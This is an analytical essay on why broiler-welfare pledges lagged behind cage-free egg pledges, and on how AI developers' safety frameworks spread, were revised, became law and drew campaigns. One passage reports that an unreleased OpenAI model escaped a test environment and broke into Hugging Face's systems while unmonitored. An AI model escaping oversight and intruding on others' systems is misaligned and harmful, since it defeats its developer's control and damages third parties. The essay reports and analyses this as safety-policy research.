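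For the Netherlands the researchers also broke the increase down. It came to 20.9 cents per kilogram of live chicken, of which housing accounted for 7.4 cents, feed for 6.8 and labour for 2.7. It would be 27.8 cents if farmers also gave up thinning, the practice of sending part of a flock to slaughter early to make room for the rest. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* gives the assumptions behind the Dutch figures:

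| | Conventional (Ross 308) | European standard (Hubbard Redbro) |
|---|---|---|
| Days to reach 2.8 kg | 42 | 49 |
| Feed per kg of growth | 1.55 kg | 1.77 kg |
| Birds in the same farm | 90,000 | 63,500 |
| Flocks per year | 7.45 | 6.52 |
| Deaths before slaughter | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The poultry industry's estimate is about twice as high. The consultancy ADAS calculated for AVEC, the European poultry trade body, that costs would rise by 37.5% per kilogram of meat (Zootecnica International, *Costs and Implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU*). An earlier Wageningen estimate, commissioned by the campaign group Eurogroup for Animals, was 18% after slaughter (Poultry World, *Economics of slow-growing broilers*). The new Wageningen figure is close to that, which is some reason to prefer it to the industry's.

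The percentage increase in cost can't by itself explain why broilers have been harder, because 19% is less than the 36% that cage-free housing added to the cost of eggs on one American farm in 2015. The difference is how much chicken the companies buy. At the Wageningen average, the standard adds about 54 cents to the cost of raising a 2.8 kg bird. For KFC's 40 million British and Irish chickens, that comes to roughly €22 million a year, more than half of what it would have cost McDonald's to switch all its American eggs to cage-free. This is only a rough guide, because the study did not cover Britain and British birds are often lighter.

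The importance of chicken to a business is a good explanation for only some of the brands that left. At KFC and Nando's, chicken is the main thing on the menu, so a higher chicken price has a large effect on the cost of a meal. Supermarkets have a similar problem because they use cheap fresh chicken to attract shoppers. But only about four of the 18 brands that left specialise in chicken. The rest include pubs, burrito bars and Italian restaurants such as Bella Italia, and these could presumably have absorbed the cost more easily.

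Cost also doesn't explain why companies gave chickens more space but kept the same breed. The Wageningen researchers attribute the extra housing and labour costs to lower density, and only the extra feed cost to breed. Switching to a slower-growing breed costs more than the feed, because farmers also raise fewer flocks a year and get less breast meat from each bird. But space is still a large part of the total extra cost, and most British supermarkets have already paid for it.

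The same is true of the forum's warning about supply. In the Dutch example, a farm that adopts the whole standard sends about 38% fewer birds to slaughter each year. The industry's figure of 44% less meat from existing barns is therefore plausible for farms that start at the highest density. A British farm that keeps its birds at 30 kg per square metre has already had most of that reduction. If it changed the breed, it would raise about one fewer flock in every eight and get somewhat less breast meat.

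Breed is also harder to change in practice. A farmer can give birds more room by ordering fewer chicks for the next flock, but a new breed needs new parent flocks, and one industry interviewee said it takes up to two years to switch the supply chain. Farmers won't switch without firm orders, and buyers say there aren't enough birds to order. Cage-free eggs faced the same problem in the 2000s, and small early pledges helped solve it.

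### Is there a real conflict with carbon targets?

Companies that missed their egg deadlines blamed demand, prices and supply. For chickens raised for meat, they have a new argument, that the better standard for the animals is worse for the climate. They are right that it is worse, but they exaggerate by how much.

The Wageningen researchers estimated that the European standard raises greenhouse gas emissions by 6.3% per kilogram of live chicken and 11% per kilogram of meat, mainly because the birds eat more. The forum's figure of 24.4% comes from the ADAS report for the industry. Nando's says switching would "almost double the carbon footprint", far more than the industry's figure.

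Advocates who quote the 11% should also mention the other results. Land use rises by 14% per kilogram of meat and phosphorus in manure by 37%. The researchers left out ammonia, which they thought might be two to three times higher, but they expect the standard to cut antibiotic use by 80 to 85%. According to UkrAgroConsult's *Animal welfare group clashes with European poultry trade organisation*, Compassion in World Farming accepts that the standard raises costs and may increase environmental impact, but argues that farmers can reduce both by changing their practices.

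To weigh chicken welfare against carbon emissions, a 2025 paper in *Nature Food* used the EU's carbon price. It found that preventing an hour of intense pain in a chicken costs less than a hundredth of a cent in emissions, according to the press release *New study reveals preventing an hour of intense pain in chickens* (2025). The result depends on how one counts hours of pain, but the figure is so low that the count would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the emissions to outweigh the welfare gain. That doesn't help a sustainability manager whose target is in tonnes of carbon. British law commits the country to net zero emissions by 2050, but nothing comparable binds companies on the breeds they use.

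The companies' behaviour makes it doubtful that carbon was the deciding reason. Selling 11% more conventional chicken adds as much to a chain's emissions as switching to the European standard and keeping sales the same. Chicken production in Britain has grown by about 20% since 2017, and nearly all of the forum's members plan to grow further. Carbon targets do seem to matter to supermarkets, whose staff say that investors ask about them. For the restaurants, the targets look more like a respectable reason to give for a decision that had several causes.

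### How much do shoppers know?

The Humane League UK blames its slow progress mainly on low public awareness. In January 2026 it surveyed 754 people chosen to represent the British public. Of these, 83% said chicken welfare was important to what they bought, but only 37% said they had heard of the problem of fast-growing chickens. 30% said they tried to avoid such chickens in supermarkets, but this fell to 17% when the group excluded people who had earlier said they didn't know about the issue. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates think even 17% is an overestimate, and they are surely right, since only about a tenth of British chickens are slower-growing.

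Labels on chicken meat do little to help shoppers tell how the birds lived. Since 2004, EU law has required egg boxes to state how the hens live, and Britain has kept the rule, but there is no equivalent rule for chicken meat. In a survey about five logos on British chicken, 74% of people understood none of them, and fewer than 1% could correctly say what standards each stood for, according to Faunalytics' *Chicken Industry Welfare Washing*.

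Researchers at the Royal Veterinary College heard much the same when they interviewed 30 people from 24 organisations between December 2022 and August 2023. The organisations included six retailers, one restaurant chain, four producers, two breeding companies, welfare charities and universities. The British Poultry Council paid for part of the work, but the interviewees came from both sides of the argument. All but one agreed that slower-growing chickens have better health or welfare, and everyone expected them to cost more.

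Retailers and producers mostly thought shoppers say they care about welfare and then buy the cheapest chicken. One retailer was discounting, giving away or throwing out about 25,000 chickens a week because it could not sell them at full price. Welfare groups and scientists answered that shoppers can't choose what they don't understand. A retailer's customers assumed ordinary chicken was free-range, and some people disliked the phrase "slower-growing" because they thought it meant the birds would suffer for longer. One welfare campaigner said cages were easy to explain, but it was harder to explain why indoor chickens need more space and why farms should use a different breed.

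Better labels alone would probably not change much. When German supermarkets introduced a standard welfare label, the market share of higher-welfare products rose by only about 2%. American shops don't have to label eggs from caged hens, yet nearly half of American hens are now cage-free. Public awareness matters more because it affects companies' reputations. Most customers can picture hens in cages and dislike the practice, but few would notice which breed of chicken a chain sells, so breaking a promise to change breeds does little harm to the chain's reputation.

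One welfare campaigner told the Royal Veterinary College team that winning over companies was more efficient than winning over shoppers, because a single signature from a company like KFC could cover so many birds. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates now accept that pledges are fragile without public support, and say their group was too quick to treat its egg campaign as a template. Campaigners had been working against cages in Britain since the 1960s, but nobody had done the same for broilers. The group is now putting more effort into publicity, including work with a television doctor on Instagram. This is sensible, but the group has some reason to overrate low public awareness as a cause of the slow progress, because it is the cause on its list that a campaign group can do most about.

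### One demand or six?

Cage-free campaigners had one simple demand, while the broiler standard has six requirements, one of them with four parts. Many companies had never looked closely at their chicken supply, and some found they didn't know where their chicken came from. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates say they should have started checking on progress much earlier.

A longer list also gave companies a way to look good without doing the hardest part. Nando's can truthfully say it met four of the six requirements, while a supermarket that still sells eggs from caged hens has no comparable claim. But if advocates had asked only for a new breed, British chickens might now have neither that breed nor the added space, light and perches. Whether campaigners should have asked for less depends on whether companies would have put the same effort into breed if it had been the only demand. The evidence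 on cost and supply suggests that most would not have.

### A stronger opponent

The British chicken industry has about three times the budget of the egg industry and an influential trade body, according to Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates. In the United States, the National Chicken Council estimates that slower-growing breeds would cost producers $9 billion, a figure the National Restaurant Association repeats to its members. Going cage-free was expected to cost American egg producers close to the same amount.

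How strongly an industry resists is hard to separate from the other causes, because an industry fights harder when it has more to lose. The egg industry was also divided, because some large producers had begun moving away from cages before most buyers asked them to. Among large American chicken producers, Perdue announced reforms early (Kell, 2016, *Perdue Is Unveiling Major New Reforms to How It Raises Chickens*) and says it can supply chicken that meets the full standard, but few others of its size have followed.

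The main differences are these:

| | Eggs | Broilers |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | No cages | Six requirements, including breed |
| Extra cost of production | 36% on one US farm in 2015 | About 19% in six EU countries |
| Role in a restaurant | Usually one ingredient | Often the main product |
| McDonald's | Pledged in 2015; met the US pledge in 2023 | Refused; met its own weaker commitments in 2024 |
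| Labels in Britain | Compulsory since 2004 | None that most shoppers understand |
| Climate objection | Rarely made | Central to the 2026 withdrawals |
| Change in Britain since 2017 | Cage-free from 52% to about 83% | Slower-growing breeds from 4–5% to about 10% |

No single row of the table explains the last one. The most convincing explanation combines high cost with low public awareness. Changing breed costs a company that sells a lot of chicken much more than changing eggs did, and the public punishes it much less for refusing. Pledges by other companies did little to change this, because a slower-growing chicken will always need more feed, however many farmers raise it. In the invented example of five firms, pledges stopped after two when pressure rose but costs did not fall. With broilers, hundreds of companies signed pledges, but follow-through then stopped.

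### Where slower-growing chickens caught on

Change has gone further in the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. Slower-growing breeds make up 55 to 60% of broilers in the Netherlands and 25% in Denmark, according to Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens*.

Dutch campaigners pressured supermarkets for years, and the government encouraged the supermarkets to act. Conventional fresh chicken began to disappear from Dutch shops in 2016. In 2021 the supermarkets decided that by the end of 2023, all their fresh chicken would have at least one star from the Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals. Some restaurant chains changed their menus, for example by using thigh meat instead of breast in a curry. People kept eating as much chicken as before. As with eggs in Michigan, shoppers had no cheaper conventional option once all the supermarkets had switched.

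This would be harder to copy in Britain. Only about 40 to 50% of Dutch chicken is sold in the Netherlands, so farmers there could keep raising conventional birds for export. British farmers sell most of their chicken at home, so nearly the whole industry would have to change. Some people the Royal Veterinary College interviewed also thought British competition law stops retailers from agreeing on such a change.

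In Norway, the change began with a producer, Norsk Kylling, which moved all its production to a slower-growing breed. It says it did so without raising prices for shoppers or increasing its overall environmental impact. It controls its whole supply chain, from breeding to processing, so savings in one part could offset costs in another. A British producer told the interviewers that Norsk Kylling also raised its birds to a heavier weight, to get the same amount of breast meat from each, and accepted a cut to what had been a generous profit margin. The producer said British companies had no such margin to give up. The rest of the Norwegian industry has since promised to phase out fast-growing breeds.

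Less is known about how Danish campaigners succeeded. A commenter on The Humane League UK's review recalls Toby Schiønning of Anima International partly crediting a catchy name, "turbochickens", for the success in Denmark and Norway. The Humane League UK calls the birds "Frankenchickens", a name it says people remember well, but the group has not had the same success, so the name can't have been the main cause.

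Campaigners in all three countries faced a market with few large sellers, but so did campaigners in Britain. The clearer difference is that Dutch supermarkets and Norsk Kylling changed all the chicken they sold, while British shops added a better chicken and kept selling the cheap one. Poultry World reports that Marks & Spencer is expanding its range of chicken that meets the full standard. The British government has said it supports moving away from fast-growing breeds, but so far only through voluntary efforts.

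## How have safety pledges spread among AI developers so far?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have been making safety pledges since 2023, usually in the form of a frontier safety framework. In it, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A company might promise, for example, that once a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the company will make it hard to trick the model into giving that help. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and about a dozen companies had one by 2025. Campaigners seem to have played only a small part in the spread of these pledges.

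### Who copied whom?

The idea came partly from outside the companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worked on it in 2023 with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he recalls that AI companies wanted to look responsible and that his group tried to design a commitment they might adopt. This approach was closer to the Humane Society's friendly meetings with food companies than to its public campaigns.

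Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 19, 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company hoped competitors would copy it, in what it calls a "race to the top". OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework that December (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts both frameworks as successes for its policy and says they came "within a few months".

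The order fits that claim, although Google DeepMind took eight months. But governments were also asking for safety policies. Before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team and promised a policy in the week before the summit. We can't tell from the public record whether it was copying Anthropic, answering the British government or following its own staff's plans. Google DeepMind's framework appeared four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

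At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, arranged by the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define which risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitments were voluntary, but many competitors faced the same request and deadline, much as food companies had in the cage-free campaigns.

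Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened. The deadline is by far the most likely reason for both. METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks by 2025, about 60% of the signatories. That is close to the 64% of cage-free pledges that companies had met by early 2026, though publishing a document is much easier than moving hens out of cages.

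| Date | Developer | What probably produced the framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic | The METR proposal and support among its own staff |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Imitation, the Bletchley summit or its own staff; unclear |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Imitation or the Seoul summit; unclear |
| February 3, 2025 | Meta | The Seoul deadline |
| February 10, 2025 | xAI (draft) | The Seoul deadline |

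### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. In 2024 it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and in April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

Other changes loosened Anthropic's policy. In October 2024 the company allowed itself six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, saying the shorter gap had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of safeguards before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its "ASL-3" security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

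Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards that month, so it narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users tricking the model, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little risk. This may well be right, but a company can't expect outsiders to accept such an argument on trust when it comes just before a deadline.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to pause training more powerful models if the company could not keep up with its own safety requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry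 should do, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to do the second.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic also says in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

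In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. The reports and goals give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now expect little from any developer's promises. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that situation arose.

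### OpenAI's framework meets a dangerous model

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing models above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to make them safer. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

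OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as stricter about when a risk has been reduced enough. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the framework better organised, and much better on the danger that models used inside OpenAI might act against the company's wishes. But the reviewer thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because the framework did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

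The 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company expected to update it before any model reached "Critical", the highest capability level, but a model reached that level first. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, which meant that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the stricter practices it now thought necessary.

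Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's response took substantial time and computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and introduced monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The announcement did not make these measures conditional on competitors doing the same.

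This is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will slow down on its own for safety, and it came six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to do so. It is less clear how much credit the framework deserves. It did require extra safeguards while OpenAI was still developing a Critical model, but the company had also just suffered an embarrassing breach. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The first framework had assigned that team most of the practical work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

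### What if a rival has weaker safeguards?

Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

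Fortune left out these conditions when it summarised the clause as a willingness to release a "critical risk" model if a rival already had. But the conditions don't stop safeguards from weakening. If the other developer has almost none, OpenAI could meet the last condition with only slightly more. The least careful company would then set the standard for any competitor with a similar clause. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its new safeguards in August 2026.

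Anthropic's conditional promises work in the opposite direction:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in building a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes the lead is significant |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
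| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but doesn't promise to. In Granovetter's terms, the second promise has the highest possible threshold, because Anthropic acts only once every relevant competitor has, so the promise can complete a cascade but can't start one.

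Both companies say they would prefer rules that bind everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together on the pace of AI development, and for governments to change the incentives and help monitor what developers do.

### How does Karnofsky judge the frameworks?

Karnofsky knows these policies well but is far from neutral. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, who is a co-founder and the company's president. He later led the work on version 3.

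In the July 2025 interview, he says he sees significant good and bad in how the frameworks turned out. His main complaint is that people took them for ironclad promises to pause. He says METR's original proposal always let a company go ahead if its competitors did, as long as it was open about doing so. The frameworks were supposed to push companies to improve their safeguards and to give regulators something to build on.

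He also thinks companies made some commitments that didn't make sense. They promised strong protection against model theft partly to stop lone terrorists from making biological weapons, but someone able to steal and run a model would probably have easier ways to do harm. He thinks companies should have changed these promises, but outsiders treated each revision as a betrayal.

Karnofsky says Anthropic's security team got more staff after telling the company it could not otherwise comply with the policy. He also credits the policy with making Anthropic build and maintain filters that block attempts to get help with weapons. He thinks a framework works best when its targets are difficult but achievable, and worst when the only way to comply is to stop.

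His evidence that frameworks can change a company's priorities is fairly persuasive because it concerns specific decisions. His account of what the frameworks were meant to promise is less persuasive. It may be true of METR's proposal, but Anthropic's own policy said the company would have to pause, and Anthropic presumably benefited when people believed this.

### What have laws made compulsory?

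California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must now write, publish and follow a safety framework. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is very little for companies of this size.

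The law lets each developer choose its thresholds and safeguards. A company can legally weaken its framework if it discloses the change, but it can't publish one standard and follow another.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognised way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must maintain a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office with reports on their models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

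Anthropic says the principles in the voluntary frameworks helped shape both sets of rules and New York's RAISE Act. Karnofsky agrees, and the resemblance between the rules and the frameworks supports this claim. So a framework may have had a lasting effect on the law even if the company later weakened it.

But the companies have kept their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The more ambitious promises may therefore remain voluntary.

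### Campaigns against AI developers

Soon after Anthropic published its safety policy, the group ControlAI ran one of the earliest campaigns, with advertisements that attacked such policies and quoted AI leaders admitting their technology could end in catastrophe. Tyler Johnston criticised the campaign in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* because he thought it would teach companies to say less about the dangers and to publish no policy at all. He pointed out that animal groups had publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a pledge on broilers, even though they still objected to how its chickens lived.

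One reader replied that the public deserved to know that people building AI thought it might be catastrophic, and that the public would reasonably ask why they were building it. Another wanted some groups to offer more praise while others applied more pressure. Johnston agreed that some groups could offer no praise at all, but said that in his experience, attacks on cage-free reform had only spread the myth that it was meaningless. The second reader found this convincing.

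In 2024 Johnston founded The Midas Project, which applies the methods he had used at The Humane League to AI companies. Its first campaign asked Cognition, a small company that makes an AI programmer called Devin, to publish a safety policy. Egg campaigners had also used the tactic of starting with a small company, but in this case no series of pledges followed.

The group then focused mostly on holding companies to their pledges. It built a website that tracked which companies had kept their Seoul commitments, much like The Humane League's rankings of food companies. xAI's draft had promised a final version within three months, and in May 2025 The Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline. xAI published the final version in August. By then it had also said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU code, so the campaign may not have been the reason.

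OpenAI has been The Midas Project's main target. In June 2025 the group and another watchdog published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents and criticism about the company's leadership and its plan to restructure. In August the group organised an open letter to demand answers about that plan. OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston and the group as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. In October the company completed a revised version of the restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had far more power over the outcome than any campaigner.

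Since SB 53 took effect, the group has also been able to invoke the law. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had violated the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required. The framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches the "High" level in any tracked category, but it lists this requirement under the ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI said it had complied, and that the requirement applied only to models that also had this ability, so the legal dispute turned on a vaguely worded sentence in the framework.

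The Midas Project has recently moved further into investigative journalism. In November 2026 its outlet, Model Republic, published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*. The article reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, and linked one campaign to a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Such reporting might damage a company's reputation, but it contains no request for a particular safety policy.

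PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, used tactics closer to the protests of the egg campaigns. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report. It published one in April 2025, some weeks after the release, and in June PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office over the delay. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied breaking them.

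### How does this compare with the egg pledges?

| | Egg pledges | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200 from early 2015 to April 2017 | About 12 from September 2023 to February 2025 |
| First moves | Caterers, after campaigns and private talks | Anthropic, after a nonprofit's proposal |
| Main outside pressure | Advocacy groups | Government summits, then laws |
| Content | One standard that advocates chose | Thresholds and safeguards that each company chose |
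| When compliance becomes expensive | When the company has to buy the eggs | When a model becomes dangerous |

The number of companies is smaller partly because only a few can afford to build the most capable models. The 12 include nearly all the leading Western developers. The first wave took 17 months, only slightly longer than the 14 months between Sodexo's pledge and Walmart's.

The egg pledges and the AI safety pledges differ most in the role of outside pressure. Public campaigns came shortly before several of the largest egg pledges, including those from Aramark and Albertsons. The leading AI developers published their frameworks first, and the campaigns mostly came later, to complain that companies had not kept their promises. None of these developers seems to have published its first framework the day before a campaign was due to begin, as Grupo Bimbo did with its plan for eggs.

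## Which parts of the egg campaigns carry over to AI developers, and which do not?

Campaigners have so far tried only some of the egg campaigns' methods on AI developers, so the case for using them depends mainly on how similar the two industries are.

Jamie Harris, who had studied how several social movements won changes, argued in 2023 for using similar campaigns on AI companies. Animal groups had won about 3,000 corporate policies in ten years, and pressure had worked for other causes too. Opponents of the death penalty had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and campaigns had probably hastened the entry of Starbucks and other chains into Fair Trade schemes. Harris thought AI safety had expert policy institutes and a few tiny protest groups (one British petition had 38 signatures) but almost nothing in between like The Humane League, whose permanent staff keep pressing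 particular companies and go public if private talks fail. Because AI safety had money, Harris suggested that its groups pay to borrow experienced campaigners from animal groups.

Some of this evidence has since weakened. Harris cited an 88% follow-through rate on cage-free pledges, but the rate had dropped to 64% by early 2026. A list of successes also can't show how often pressure fails. In a reply to Harris, Tyler Johnston suggested the fossil fuel industry as a counterexample. He thought bad publicity had done little to slow it because selling oil often earns far more than the publicity costs.

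Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He agreed that only government rules could make the risk from AI really low. But he said interest groups fight over every line of a law, whereas a food company might sign a pledge after ten protesters turned up. Such campaigns work, he said, only because some measures cost companies little and still help animals a good deal. He thinks AI has many such measures, and that it would be a shame to neglect them while waiting for something better. Getting Kroger's pledge in 2016 took about as little pressure as he described, but making Kroger keep it takes more.

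### What would giving in cost an AI developer?

Johnston's rule was that a company gives in when it expects holding out to cost at least as much as agreeing. A food company could estimate the cost of agreeing. For McDonald's, cage-free eggs would have cost very roughly $40 million a year. Johnston worried that an AI developer could not put an upper limit on that cost. If the technology is as valuable as the developers believe, they might lose almost any amount of money by falling even slightly behind. Johnston's example was Google, which had over 90% of the web search market but still went into "code-red" mode when rivals released AI chatbots.

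Harris replied that campaigners could use the race to their advantage, because if losing a few months hurts a company so much, a campaign that could delay it by a few months is a powerful threat. This partly changed Johnston's mind. He wrote that he was now much less certain, because competition makes companies lose more from bad publicity and other setbacks, as well as from safeguards.

The reply is right only for campaigns that delay a developer. Suppose each week of delay costs a developer $1 billion, adding a safeguard would take two weeks, and a campaign would distract the company enough to delay it by three. The developer should agree to the safeguard, even if a week is worth $10 billion, because the losses from the safeguard and the campaign grow in proportion. Now suppose the campaign would lose the company $3 billion in cancelled subscriptions instead. The developer should still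 agree if a week is worth $1 billion, but it should refuse if a week is worth $10 billion, because the safeguard would then cost $20 billion. So far, campaigners' petitions, open letters and demonstrations have embarrassed companies, but there is little sign that they slow companies down.

The sums are much larger than for eggs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists computing deals worth $500 billion among the company's recent decisions. Even spread over ten years, that would be about $4 billion a month, or a hundred times what McDonald's would have paid for cage-free eggs in a year. A pause in training would waste only part of this, because the company could use the same computers to serve customers.

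Still, developers do accept the cost of some safety measures, such as OpenAI's two-week training pause and new monitoring in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of steps that he said had been very costly to the company, including strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei was defending his own record, but Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, accepts that the costs were substantial. He adds that other considerations had forced the company to take several of these steps.

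Johnston's worry therefore applies mainly to demands that a developer slow down or stop. A developer can estimate the cost of a filter or a monitoring system about as well as a restaurant chain can estimate the cost of eggs.

### Would one pledge help to win the next?

A grocer's cage-free pledge made it less risky for its competitors to pledge too, but a developer that slows down may have the opposite effect on its rivals. Karnofsky thinks many people in the industry either don't believe in the dangers or don't mind taking the risk. He says they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out of the race, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who want to work at the frontier.

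A cascade of pledges would stop almost at once if each pledge raised costs for the remaining companies. In the invented example of five food companies, all five pledged because each pledge raised the pressure on the rest by 1 and lowered their costs by 1. If each pledge raises their costs by 1 instead, the company with a cost of 2 still pledges, but the next one refuses because its cost is now 5 and the pressure on it is only 4.

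Measures that don't slow a developer down could still spread as cage-free pledges did. Karnofsky says one reason he likes working at an AI company is that he can take an idea for a safeguard, find the hundred ways it breaks, and fix them until it puts little burden on the company. Other companies can then copy the finished version. Early egg pledges similarly gave farmers a reason to build barns that later buyers could use.

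AI companies can't easily copy each other's safety practices. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at these companies read competitors' safety reports for ideas, but the reports rarely include enough practical detail to help much. Sharing the details privately with a competitor is difficult legally and socially. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so she has seen how these companies operate more closely than most outsiders have.

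### Is there a demand as simple as "no cages"?

In 2023 Johnston found that people could name promising kinds of demands but few specific ones. He worried that campaigners would therefore win only vague promises from AI developers, since companies prefer vague language. A food company, for example, will happily say it is committed to animal welfare but is much more reluctant to promise to meet a particular certifier's cage-free rules.

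Karnofsky also expects that, in AI, working out what to demand will take more effort than protesting. Once someone has found a cheap and useful measure, he thinks "a little bit of whining" might be enough to get developers to adopt it, because they already compete for staff by saying that they care about safety.

Campaigners have more to choose from now than they did in 2023. These are rough judgements of how some possible demands compare:

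| Demand | How could an outsider check it? | Cost to the developer | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report with every new model | See whether the report exists | Low | Small and indirect |
| Give outside evaluators permanent access | Ask the evaluators | Low in money, but exposes secrets | Indirect; depends on what they can publish |
| Block requests for help with biological weapons | Try to get past the filters | Moderate | Direct, but only for this danger |
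| Monitor the AI agents that work inside the company | Only with inside access | Moderate | Direct, but hard to measure |
| Pause training until there is strong evidence of safety | Only with inside access and an agreed definition of "strong" | Very high | Possibly large |

The demands on AI developers that would improve safety the most tend to be the hardest to check or the most expensive. Advocates for hens were lucky that removing cages was easy to check, affordable and a real improvement for the birds.

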